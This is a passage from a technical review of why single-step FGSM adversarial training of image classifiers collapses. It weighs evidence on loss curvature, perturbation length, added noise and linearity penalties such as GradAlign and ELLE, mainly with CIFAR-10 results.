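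$$1-\cos\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2},$$

where $(Hv)_\perp$ is the part of $Hv$ perpendicular to the gradient $g$, the only part that turns it.

In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, both this cosine and the usual gradient alignment began to fall at update 3,775, but FGSM and PGD accuracy did not visibly separate until about update 3,825. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another early sign. Before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images, which could not happen if the loss were linear.

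These observations make it unlikely that the loss becomes non-linear only after robustness is lost. They are weaker evidence that non-linearity causes the collapse, because accuracy changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary. The loss can curve a great deal before that happens, so a continuous measure would detect the change earlier even if non-linearity and the collapse had a common cause. FGSM may also have been weakening during those 50 updates without yet affecting accuracy.

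### How multi-step training restrains curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training lowers curvature. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks, already trained on clean images, on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Starting from trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other changes that occur when a network learns from scratch. At 100 random test images, the eigenvalues of the Hessian were much smaller after fine-tuning on both datasets.

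This result is compatible with the rise in curvature under PGD training, because the two comparisons have different starting points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started with a network whose loss was already strongly curved from ordinary training, whereas Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started with random weights. Adversarial training can leave the loss less curved than ordinary training does, but still more curved than in an untrained network.

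After fine-tuning, simple attacks were nearly as effective as stronger ones. The table gives the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at $\epsilon=4/255$.

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between accuracy under FGSM and under 20-step PGD shrank from 37.8 points to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to the lower curvature, which lets an attack succeed with few gradient steps.

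A quadratic model of the loss suggests why training on multi-step attacks holds curvature down and FGSM training may not. Writing $s$ for the vector of gradient signs, the loss at the FGSM point is

$$\ell(x)+\epsilon\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\,s^\top H s .$$

Only the curvature along $s$ appears in this expression. Training can reduce the FGSM loss by making that curvature negative, whatever happens in other directions. The true worst case is harder to reduce in this way. For any allowed perturbation $\delta$, the ball also contains $-\delta$, and the first-order term is non-negative at one of the two. The quadratic term is the same at both, so

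$$\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[\ell(x+\delta')-\ell(x)\big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta\qquad\text{for every allowed }\delta .$$

Keeping the worst-case loss low therefore rules out a strong upward bend in any direction. In the earlier two-pixel example, the FGSM loss changes by $1.2-c$ and the loss at the corner $(1,-1)$ changes by $0.8+c$, so increasing the interaction $c$ lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount. Training on FGSM examples would tend to increase $c$, while training on PGD examples would reduce it once PGD reached the other corner.

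PGD training can limit curvature only if it takes enough steps to find the regions where the loss is highly curved. Qin and colleagues trained a wide 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$ with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 PGD steps. With one or two steps, the worst-case linearization error was on the order of 10, more than four times the loss of a classifier that guesses uniformly among the ten classes. With four or more steps, it was on the order of 0.1.

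Qin and colleagues' result for two steps differs from that of Kim and colleagues, who found no distortion in a ResNet-18 trained with two-step PGD. Kim and colleagues looked only along the FGSM path, while Qin and colleagues searched the whole ball and used a different network. Whether two steps are enough may depend on the setting.

High curvature also makes a network easier to attack, quite apart from its effect on FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove a bound on the smallest perturbation $r^*$, measured by its L2 length, that raises the loss by the amount $m$ needed for misclassification. If the loss is quadratic and $\nu$ is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, assumed to be positive, then

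$$\|r^*\|_2\ge\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu m}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

With $\|g\|_2=m=1$, the bound is 0.73 for $\nu=1$ and 0.13 for $\nu=100$. A hundredfold increase in curvature would reduce the guaranteed distance to an adversarial example by 82%, even if the gradient at the image stayed the same. The bound is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature, which is nearly the case in adversarially fine-tuned networks. High curvature can therefore bring adversarial examples closer to the image, as well as make a single-step attack miss them.

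### Adding a pattern to every image

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues modified CIFAR-10 in order to find out what drives curvature up in the first place. They gave each class $y$ a fixed pattern $v(y)$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, and added it to every image of that class with strength $\beta$:

$$\tilde x=x+\beta\,v(y).$$

The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves ranging from coarse to fine. The patterns used are coarse waves, which overlap strongly with the content of natural photographs. They match the labels perfectly in both the training and test images of the modified data, so a network can classify clean images from the pattern alone.

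This shortcut is much less reliable under attack. With $\epsilon=6/255$, an attack can cancel three quarters of the pattern. Consider a simplified case with two classes, whose patterns are $v$ and $-v$, and a linear classifier that looks only at the pattern. It withstands every attack on an image if

$$\frac{|v\cdot x|}{d}<\beta-\epsilon=\frac{2}{255}.$$

The left side is the photograph's contribution along the pattern, averaged over the pixel values. A photograph that is somewhat brighter where the pattern is dark easily exceeds this limit. To classify such images robustly, the network must combine the pattern with information from the photograph. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove the corresponding result for perturbations bounded in the L2 norm.

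On ordinary images, FGSM training does not collapse at $\epsilon=4/255$ or $6/255$. With the patterns added, it collapsed at both values when the pattern strength $\beta$ was close to $\epsilon$. Much weaker patterns made no difference, and with much stronger ones the network could be robust using the patterns alone. Adding patterns also caused collapse on other datasets, in a wider network, and when random patterns replaced the coarse waves. Because only the data changed between these runs, they are evidence that the data can cause the collapse, which observing ordinary training could not establish.

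Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested the networks on unmodified images and on images with another class's pattern, to find out which information the networks used. A network trained without attacks relied only on the patterns. Its accuracy was almost perfect when the patterns matched the images' classes and almost zero when they were swapped. A PGD network used both the patterns and the photographs. The FGSM network did the same until about epoch 8, but after the collapse it used only the patterns.

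Curvature also depended on the strength of the patterns. At $\epsilon=6/255$ and $\beta=2/255$, the FGSM network ignored the patterns, and its curvature rose moderately and then stayed stable. At $\beta=20/255$, it relied on the patterns alone, which required little curvature. Curvature exploded only at $\beta=8/255$, where the network collapsed. The rise at $\beta=2/255$ shows that learning ordinary photographs increases curvature even without an added pattern.

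### Removing the overlap

As a control, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed from each photograph everything that lies in the directions of the patterns, and then added the class pattern as before:

$$\tilde x^{\perp}=P_{\mathcal V^\perp}(x)+\beta\,v(y).$$

$P_{\mathcal V^\perp}$ projects onto the space perpendicular to all ten patterns. This removes at most ten of the 3,072 dimensions and leaves the photograph with no component along any pattern. Curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD, and training did not collapse at any tested combination of $\beta$ and $\epsilon$. The network did not use the patterns when $\beta$ was below $\epsilon$, and did not use the photographs when $\beta$ was above $\epsilon$.

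Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues infer that curvature increases because the network has to combine overlapping features. In their account, the added non-linearity makes FGSM fail, and once training no longer enforces robustness, the network returns to the easily learned patterns. They also trained simple classifiers on the outputs of the networks' penultimate layers to measure how much those layers had learned about the original photographs. Under PGD training, this information and curvature both grew. In the control, both stayed low. Under FGSM training on overlapping data, the information grew until the collapse and then declined, while curvature stayed very high. Combining features could explain the early rise in curvature, but not why curvature remains high after the network has stopped combining them.

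The control shows that adding an easily learned pattern is not enough to cause a collapse, since it kept the same patterns, labels and training method and removed only the overlap. But removing the overlap also made the task much easier. At $\beta=8/255$ and $\epsilon=6/255$, a linear classifier that uses only the patterns can be robust, so the network no longer needs to learn anything about the photographs. Curvature might have stayed low because the task was simple, whether or not combining features requires curvature. A stricter control would remove the overlap but keep the task about as hard.

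The projection may also have affected training by changing the photographs themselves, because coarse waves carry much of the content of a natural image. It isn't clear whether the combinations that didn't collapse included $\epsilon=8/255$, at which FGSM training collapses even on ordinary images. If they did, the projection prevented a collapse that the added patterns didn't cause.

The control also removes high curvature and the collapse together, so it cannot show that one leads to the other. A more direct test would lower the curvature while keeping the overlap. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues came close by training on the overlapping data with a penalty on low gradient alignment and, separately, with FGSM applied after adding strong random noise to the inputs. Both methods could prevent the collapse, but some values of $\beta$ required stronger settings, which also produced lower curvature.

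Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that robustness can require non-linearity. They construct data in which one coordinate separates the classes perfectly, but many points lie so close to the threshold that a small perturbation moves them across it. For those points, a robust classifier has to use the parity of $k$ other coordinates (whether an odd or even number of them equal one). A polynomial needs degree $k$ to represent parity, so no linear classifier is robust when $k$ is greater than one.

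The proof does not imply that the loss must be curved inside the perturbation ball. The robust classifier it constructs gives the same answer throughout the ball around every data point, and all its non-linearity lies between the balls. A network could in principle combine features in the same way and leave the loss almost flat near each image. Whether gradient descent tends to produce curvature near the images as a side effect is an empirical question.

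### Perturbations after the collapse

On the modified data, FGSM perturbations aligned noticeably with the pattern of the image's class before the collapse. Afterwards, the cosine between the perturbation and the pattern quickly fell to the level expected for two random vectors. Because the network now relied entirely on the patterns, FGSM was no longer attacking the information that determined the network's predictions. The perturbations also shifted from mostly low spatial frequencies to increasingly high ones.

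Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take this as evidence that the increased curvature broke FGSM. The loss of alignment fits that explanation but does not by itself account for the failure, because PGD perturbations also did not point along the patterns on the collapsed network, yet still fooled it. The PGD perturbations must therefore have worked by some means other than attacking the patterns.

The shift to fine waves suggests that fine detail in the images might contribute to the collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images without added patterns, by keeping only the coarser waves in each image. In the table, robust accuracy is accuracy against PGD with 50 steps from each of ten random starts.

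| Images and epsilon | FGSM training, clean | FGSM training, robust | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8/255 | 85.6% | 0.0% | 80.9% | 50.6% |
| Filtered, 8/255 | 81.1% | 47.0% | 80.3% | 49.7% |
| Original, 16/255 | 76.3% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 29.2% |
| Filtered, 16/255 | 78.6% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 28.4% |

At $8/255$, removing a few of the highest-frequency components prevented the collapse and brought FGSM training within three percentage points of PGD training. At $16/255$, no amount of filtering helped. PGD training still reached 28.4% on the filtered images, so they contained enough information to train a robust classifier at this $\epsilon$. A related method, which places the filter inside the network's downsampling layers, reached 45.9% at $8/255$ but also fell to 0.0% at $16/255$.

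Fine detail in the images therefore contributes to the collapse in one setting, but it cannot be the general cause. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that features that are robust at $8/255$ may no longer be robust at $16/255$, so coarser features can take over the role of the fine ones. They report only accuracies for this experiment, so it provides little evidence about curvature. It is also unclear how filtering the images protects FGSM, since the attack can still add fine noise to them.

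High curvature might also explain why PGD missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found on the modified ImageNet-100 at $\epsilon=4/255$, although the two attacks agreed on the other datasets. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that the curvature that makes single-step attacks fail had become high enough on ImageNet-100 to make PGD fail too. That is plausible, but they report no curvature measurements for ImageNet-100. AutoAttack also uses loss functions that PGD does not, and one of its attacks needs no gradients. It could therefore also find examples that PGD misses when the gradients of the cross-entropy loss are too small for PGD to follow.

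## Whether shorter perturbations prevent the collapse

The possible error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the step length, so if this error causes the collapse, shorter steps should be safer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the same reasoning to argue that a random start helps FGSM training only because it makes the average perturbation shorter.

### How much a random start shortens the perturbation

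For a starting point drawn uniformly from the ball and a step size $\alpha$ between 0 and $2\epsilon$, they calculate the root-mean-square L2 length of the final perturbation:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_{\mathrm{RS}}\|_2^2}=\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

The mean length cannot exceed this value and comes very close to it in high dimensions. The formula comes from averaging over the random start. With the recommended step of $1.25\,\epsilon$, the perturbation of a pixel value with a positive derivative starts uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ and moves up by $1.25\,\epsilon$. In 62.5% of cases it overshoots $\epsilon$, and projection clips it back to $\epsilon$. In the other cases it is uniformly distributed between $0.25\,\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The mean square is $0.625\,\epsilon^2+0.375\times0.4375\,\epsilon^2=0.789\,\epsilon^2$,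 and its square root is $0.89\,\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=8/255$, the perturbation is about as long as a plain FGSM step of $7/255$.

The proof assumes that the sign of a derivative is independent of the pixel's starting value. This is exactly true if the gradient is constant in the ball, but it can fail if the noise flips the sign, as it may after a collapse.

This length also doesn't match the argument it is meant to support. The formula measures the distance from the clean image, but the linearization error depends on the distance from the random starting point, where the attack computes its gradient. Under the same assumption, the mean square of that distance is $\alpha^2-\alpha^3/(3\epsilon)$ per pixel value. Its square root is $0.95\,\epsilon$ for the recommended step, so a random start shortens the step by only 5% by this measure.

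### Shortening the step without randomness

If only the perturbation's length matters, plain FGSM with a step of $7/255$ should do as well as FGSM with a random start at $8/255$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, stopping each run early and averaging over five runs. Robust accuracy, measured here and below using PGD with 50 steps from each of ten random starts, was 45.35% with the shorter step and 45.60% with the random start. Plain FGSM with the full $8/255$ step reached 36.35%, so this improvement did not require randomness.

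However, the experiment does not show that length is the reason, because a weaker push along the gradient signs could be what helps. With a random start and the recommended step, the average pixel value moves by $0.86\,\epsilon$, or $6.9/255$, in the direction of its gradient sign. The two attacks therefore also match in how far they push along the gradient signs, and so in the increase in loss that the linear approximation predicts.

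Because of early stopping, we also can't tell whether the shorter step prevents the collapse or only delays it. Training with a step of $7/255$ is the same as plain FGSM training at $\epsilon=7/255$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that, without early stopping, plain FGSM training worked only up to $\epsilon=6/255$. The shorter step probably gave the network more time to become robust before it collapsed.

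Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs without early stopping and tested the final networks at $\epsilon=8/255$. Steps of up to $5/255$ avoided the collapse, and $5/255$ gave a robust accuracy of 36.4%. Robust accuracy was 0.1% at $6/255$ and 0.0% at $7/255$. A short enough step prevents the collapse, but the network then trains on a smaller ball than the one used for testing. With a step of $1/255$, robust accuracy was only 20.1%.

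### Variety as an alternative explanation

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. PGD training succeeds even when restricted to corners, which is evidence against the idea that a network must be trained on perturbations from the interior of the ball. It is weaker evidence about single-step attacks, because PGD already finds good corners.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested the idea on single-step training. They started the attack at a random corner and used a step of $1.5\,\epsilon$, so that after clipping, each pixel value had moved by either $0.5\,\epsilon$ or $\epsilon$. The best network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 42.72%, compared with 42.69% for an ordinary random start, so a few discrete values were enough to match the ordinary start's accuracy.

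In another experiment, they started the step at one random point but computed the gradient at a second, which they moved gradually away from the first. Before the collapse, the perturbations were about as varied as with an ordinary random start, but training collapsed earlier the further apart the two points were. This fits the account based on local linearity, because a gradient from elsewhere in the ball is useful only if the gradient changes little across the ball. It is evidence against explaining the collapse by the perturbation's length measured from the clean image, because that length is the same for both methods as long as the noise doesn't affect the gradient signs.

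### Equal lengths with different outcomes

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested the effect of length most directly, by holding it constant. They computed random-start perturbations with various step sizes, then stretched each one to the L2 length of a full FGSM perturbation, so some pixel values moved by more than $\epsilon$. A perturbation computed with a small step is mostly random, and a larger step turns it toward the gradient signs. The table gives the final robust accuracy and the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient signs, with the cosine calculated for a constant gradient.

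| Step before stretching | Cosine with the gradient signs | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 ε | 0.39 | 34.2% | 19.2% |
| 0.5 ε | 0.66 | 36.4% | 19.0% |
| 0.75 ε | 0.83 | 36.4% | 0.0% |
| ε | 0.92 | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| Plain FGSM | 1.00 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Within each column, the perturbations have the same length, but only those closest to the gradient signs lead to a collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli conclude that direction matters as well as length. However, more random directions can also produce less robust networks. At $8/255$, the best network saved during training was more robust with a step of $0.75\,\epsilon$ (43.8%) than with $0.25\,\epsilon$ (34.1%).

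The length explanation still fails if we count only the part of the perturbation that lies along the gradient signs. At $12/255$, the stretched perturbation with a cosine of 0.66 has a component of about $7.9/255$ in that direction and does not cause a collapse, whereas a plain FGSM step of $6/255$ does. Mixing in noise seems to let the network withstand a larger component along the gradient signs.

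### Longer perturbations that prevent the collapse

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, took this further with a method called N-FGSM. It adds uniform noise of up to $k$ to every pixel value, computes the gradient at the noisy image and takes a full FGSM step from there. By default $k=2\epsilon$, and the method does not project the result back into the ball, so a pixel value can change by as much as $3\epsilon$. If the noise and the gradient signs are independent, the root-mean-square length is

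$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{k^2}{3}+\epsilon^2}=1.53\,\epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

N-FGSM's perturbation is 53% longer than that of plain FGSM and 72% longer than that of FGSM with a random start and the recommended step. Yet N-FGSM prevents the collapse at large $\epsilon$, where both other methods fail. De Jorge and colleagues point out that this contradicts the explanation based on length.

They treat the noise as data augmentation, separate from the attack, and argue that clipping around the clean image discards part of the attack step. With noise of up to $2\epsilon$ and a constant gradient, clipping would remove half of the FGSM step on average. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had already found that random-start training was more stable without projection. At a step size of $\epsilon$, removing projection raised the largest $\epsilon$ at which training worked from $8/255$ to $11/255$, although it also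 made the perturbations about 41% longer.

The next table compares these methods at $\epsilon=8/255$. Lengths are in units of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, the length of a full FGSM step, and are again calculated assuming that the noise does not affect the gradient signs. All outcomes except N-FGSM's come from Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli.

| Training perturbation | Length from the clean image | Length from the point of the gradient | Collapse |
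|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step 5/255 | 0.63 | 0.63 | no |
| FGSM, step 6/255 | 0.75 | 0.75 | yes |
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Random start, step ε | 0.82 | 0.82 | no |
| Random start, step ε, gradient from a separate random point | 0.82 | 1.00 | yes |
| Random start, step ε, no projection | 1.15 | 1.00 | no |
| N-FGSM | 1.53 | 1.00 | no |

Neither length separates the runs that collapsed from those that didn't. Plain FGSM becomes unstable somewhere between 0.63 and 0.75, but methods that add noise remain stable well beyond that range.

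N-FGSM's success shows that long perturbations need not cause a collapse, but it does not refute the account based on local linearity. The linearization error depends on curvature as well as length, and training with noise may reduce the curvature. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around images at the end of training. The loss surface was distorted after FGSM training, with or without a random start. After N-FGSM training it was not distorted, and it resembled that of a network trained with a penalty on non-linearity. They infer that strong noise implicitly smooths the loss surface. The plots are consistent with this, but the surface would look smoother in any network that had avoided the collapse, whatever the reason.

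The step size still matters when noise is added. With noise of up to $\epsilon$ and no projection, a step of $1.25\,\epsilon$ gave a robust accuracy of 49.68% at $\epsilon=8/255$, while a step of $1.5\,\epsilon$ led to collapse. Longer steps needed more noise to avoid collapse.

### Shorter perturbations that fail

On ImageNet at $\epsilon=6/255$, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the opposite of what the length explanation predicts. Random-start training collapsed after about three epochs and ended with 0.1% robust accuracy, while training with the longer, full FGSM step ended with 20.6%. They ran each method only once and note that the result conflicts with their findings on smaller datasets.

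De Jorge and colleagues obtained the opposite result on ImageNet with the same type of network and the same $\epsilon$. In their figures, reprinted in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025), full-step FGSM fell to 0.08%, while FGSM with a random start kept 16.49%. Because these results conflict, the ImageNet runs are weak evidence for or against the length explanation. They suggest that near the limit the outcome depends on details of training that neither explanation includes.

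One-step DeepFool is a clearer case of short perturbations failing to protect a network. Its perturbations became too short as the network lost its robustness. The collapse was partly responsible for this, since the length of the perturbations depends on the network's gradients. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli suggest that the shrinking steps slowed the collapse, which took about 30 epochs instead of one. That is plausible, but the two attacks also differ in other ways.

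This case is consistent with the prediction that shorter steps have smaller linearization errors. The linear approximation can be accurate in the small region a short step covers but provide no information about the rest of the ball. Local linearity would make a full-sized step effective, but a tiny step is a poor substitute for the worst perturbation, however accurate the approximation is.

### Gradients concentrated in a few pixel values

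Mehouachi and Jabari propose that the collapse results from the norm that limits the attack together with the way the gradient is distributed over the pixel values. They noticed that single-step training collapsed under an L-infinity limit but not under an L2 limit, and studied the norms in between. For a limit $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$ with $p\ge2$, the single-step attack is

$$\delta_i=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

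With $p=2$ the step points along the gradient, so pixel values with small derivatives barely change. As $p$ grows, the changes become more equal in size, and in the limit the formula becomes FGSM.

To measure how many pixel values carry the gradient, they adapt the participation ratio, a quantity from quantum mechanics:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2.$$

$\mathrm{PR}_1$ equals $d$ if all derivatives have the same magnitude and 1 if only one of them is nonzero. The cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}$. In the earlier example of a gradient with one component of 1 and 3,071 components of 0.001, $\mathrm{PR}_1$ is about 17 and the cosine is 0.07. FGSM then moves almost perpendicular to the gradient, because it changes thousands of nearly irrelevant pixel values by the full $\epsilon$.

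Concentration alone does not make FGSM fail, since FGSM is exact on any linear loss, but it does make the attack more vulnerable to curvature. Since $\|g\|_1=\|g\|_2\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1}$, the earlier condition under which FGSM is certain to raise the loss becomes

$$\frac{\|g\|_2\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1}}{d}>\tfrac12\,\Lambda\,\epsilon .$$

For a gradient of fixed length, a hundredfold drop in $\mathrm{PR}_1$ lowers the maximum curvature $\Lambda$ at which FGSM is safe by a factor of ten. On this reading, the account adds $\mathrm{PR}_1$ as a variable to the local-linearity explanation rather than competing with it.

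In a wide 28-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio fell sharply as the collapse began. As with the drop in gradient alignment, it is unclear whether this fall or the collapse came first.

The experiments with different norms do not separate the effect of a perturbation's concentration from the effect of its length. The L2 training that remained stable used $\epsilon=32/255$, which allows perturbations of length 0.125, whereas an FGSM perturbation at $8/255$ has length 1.74. Intermediate norms also shorten the attack, to at most $\epsilon\,d^{1/2-1/p}$, which for CIFAR-10 is 61% of the FGSM length at $p=16$ and 78% at $p=32$. Mehouachi and Jabari found that CIFAR-10 training remained stable for $p$ up to somewhere between 16 and 32. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments with a different network, shortening the FGSM step alone prevented the collapse only up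 to somewhere between 63% and 75% of the full length. A lower $p$ might therefore help mainly by shortening the perturbation.

Mehouachi and Jabari recommend choosing $p$ separately for each image, with a lower value when the gradient is more concentrated. This method avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and reached a robust accuracy of 19.79% on ImageNet at $6/255$. A fairer test of their account would be to rescale these perturbations to the length of the FGSM perturbation and see whether training remained stable.

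They also prove that adding noise to a gradient usually makes it less concentrated if the noise exceeds enough of the small components, and offer this as a reason noisy training helps. However, the lemma covers noise added directly to the gradient, while N-FGSM adds noise to the image, which changes the gradient in a way that depends on the curvature of the loss.

### Length as a modifier

Changing only the step size of plain FGSM can start or prevent a collapse, so length has a causal influence, at least in combination with the stronger attack that a longer step produces. But the length at which training fails isn't fixed. It depends on the amount of noise, the direction of the perturbation and probably the distribution of the gradient. Length is therefore better described as a modifier of the risk than as its source. It is also a misleading proxy in comparisons between plain FGSM and noisy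 variants, because the noise that changes the length can also make the network more tolerant of long steps. The noise's effect on the loss surface during training matters more than how far it moves the image.

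## Whether local linearity is sufficient or necessary for lasting robustness

If the shape of the loss surface matters more than the length of the step, then keeping the surface nearly linear should prevent the collapse even with full-length FGSM steps. Several groups have tested this by adding a penalty on non-linearity to the training loss, and their results provide evidence on whether local linearity is sufficient for lasting robustness. Researchers have to look for networks that stay robust without local linearity to find out whether it is also necessary.

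Local linearity alone cannot be sufficient for robustness. A network that gives every image the same class scores has zero linearization error, because its loss doesn't depend on the pixel values, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%. The narrower claim worth testing is that FGSM training does not collapse as long as the loss stays nearly linear in the perturbation ball.

### A penalty on misaligned gradients

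Andriushchenko and Flammarion call their penalty GradAlign. It is one minus the gradient alignment, and they add it to the FGSM loss:

$$\ell(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})+\lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a random point in the ball and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They compared GradAlign with CURE, which also penalizes changes in the gradient's length, and with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient at the clean image, all added to the same FGSM loss. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs without early stopping, averaged over five runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD with 50 steps from each of ten starts, at the $\epsilon$ used in training.

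| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02 ± 0.04% | 73.76% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| FGSM and gradient-norm penalty | 77.47% | 46.69 ± 1.27% | 56.44% | 13.64 ± 11.2% |
| FGSM and CURE | 80.20% | 47.25 ± 0.21% | 62.39% | 25.38 ± 0.29% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 58.46% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88% | 50.04 ± 0.79% | 60.28% | 33.24 ± 0.52% |

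At $16/255$, GradAlign raised robust accuracy from zero to 87% of what ten-step PGD training achieved, using the same full-length step that fails without it. Early stopping preserved only 22.24% robust accuracy for FGSM with a random start, so the GradAlign network must have kept gaining robustness after the point where such training usually collapses.

When the penalty weight $\lambda$ was small, some or all runs collapsed at a perturbation size of $16/255$. Where only some collapsed, robust accuracy varied widely between runs. Average robust accuracy was highest at $\lambda=2$, stayed at 26% or more for values from 0.25 to 4, and declined slowly above that. A penalty that is too weak therefore seems to lower the chance that a run survives, rather than leaving every network moderately robust. This would fit a feedback loop that either starts or doesn't. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose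 $\lambda$ by its results on test images, which favours their method, but probably only slightly, because a wide range of values worked.

Two-step PGD training collapsed in some runs at $16/255$ and in none at $8/255$. At $16/255$, adding GradAlign raised its robust accuracy from 9.92% to 29.80% and cut the standard deviation from 14.00 points to 0.42. At $8/255$, robust accuracy went from 48.43% to 47.76%. On SVHN, GradAlign likewise gave a large gain at $12/255$, where some runs had failed, and none at $8/255$. GradAlign therefore seems to help by preventing collapse, since a general improvement in robustness should have appeared at the smaller $\epsilon$ too.

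GradAlign can also prevent the collapse without matching the robustness of PGD training. On SVHN at $8/255$, FGSM with GradAlign reached 42.08%, compared with 52.08% for ten-step PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at $16/255$, its robust accuracy of 28.88% fell to 20.56% under AutoAttack, a drop of eight points, compared with three at $8/255$. The penalty prevented a collapse even at $\epsilon=32/255$, but this is weak evidence that local linearity is sufficient, because the network classified only 23.07% of clean images and 12.93% of attacked ones correctly, not much better than chance.

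When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added GradAlign to the ordinary loss on clean images, without adversarial examples, robustness did not improve significantly. One would expect this because GradAlign ignores the length of the gradient, so a steep but straight loss surface satisfies it perfectly. CURE, which does depend on length, had reached 36.3% at $8/255$ under 20-step PGD, also without training on adversarial examples. How much robustness linearity provides by itself therefore depends on how one measures linearity. Gradient alignment provides almost no robustness by itself, and its benefit comes from keeping the FGSM examples useful.

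### Penalties on the linearization error

Li and Yu's method, SEAT, penalizes the linearization error at the perturbation that its training attack finds. On CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, SEAT reached 50.9% robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten starts, compared with 49.0% for TRADES in the same experiments. TRADES did better under AutoAttack, with 46.4% against SEAT's 45.8%.

SEAT is a weaker test of sufficiency than these scores suggest, because it changes several things at once. Its attack starts at a random point and replaces the cross-entropy with the sum of the linearity penalty and the margin between the highest wrong class score and the correct one. Training also uses Flooding, which replaces the loss $L$ with $|L-b|+b$ for a fixed level $b$, so the weight update pushes $L$ back up once it falls below $b$. Flooding alone could hinder a collapse, because the training loss drops sharply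 when FGSM fails.

When Li and Yu removed only the linearity penalty, accuracy fell from 54.08% to 46.06% under PGD and from 45.8% to 42.2% under AutoAttack, but the network did not collapse. Other parts of the method, or the short schedule of 30 epochs, were evidently enough to prevent that. The penalty adds some robustness, though less than half as much under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, as under PGD. The comparison does not show whether the penalty prevents collapse.

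Abad Rocamora and colleagues provide a cleaner test by adding a penalty, ELLE, to plain FGSM training without changing the attack. ELLE is the square of the three-point error. At $8/255$, FGSM alone collapsed, and both the three-point error and the gradient misalignment rose sharply as accuracy under 20-step PGD fell. With ELLE, accuracy grew steadily and both measures stayed close to zero. ELLE does not penalize gradient misalignment, yet the gradients stayed aligned, which suggests that the two measures respond to the same change in the surface.

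Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found that ELLE did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at any $\epsilon$ up to $26/255$, whether training lasted 30 or 200 epochs. After 200 epochs at $26/255$, a wide 28-layer residual network had 0.00% accuracy under 20-step PGD when trained with N-FGSM and 14.25% when trained with ELLE. Adding a linearity penalty to N-FGSM in a 30-epoch run at the same $\epsilon$ raised AutoAttack accuracy from 3.31% to 12.22%. These results matter more for the question of sufficiency than small differences between methods that all avoid collapse, because training in these settings fails without the linearity penalty.

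The adaptive variant, ELLE-A, is the most informative. It starts with no penalty, switches it on when the current batch's linearization error exceeds the average of earlier values by more than two standard deviations, and then lets it fade. At $8/255$, ELLE-A reached 44.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.78% for the constant penalty. In the first 15 epochs, plain FGSM training had about ten times the linearization error of ELLE but had not collapsed. FGSM training can therefore succeed with a moderately non-linear loss, and the sudden rise in linearization error seems to be what needs preventing.

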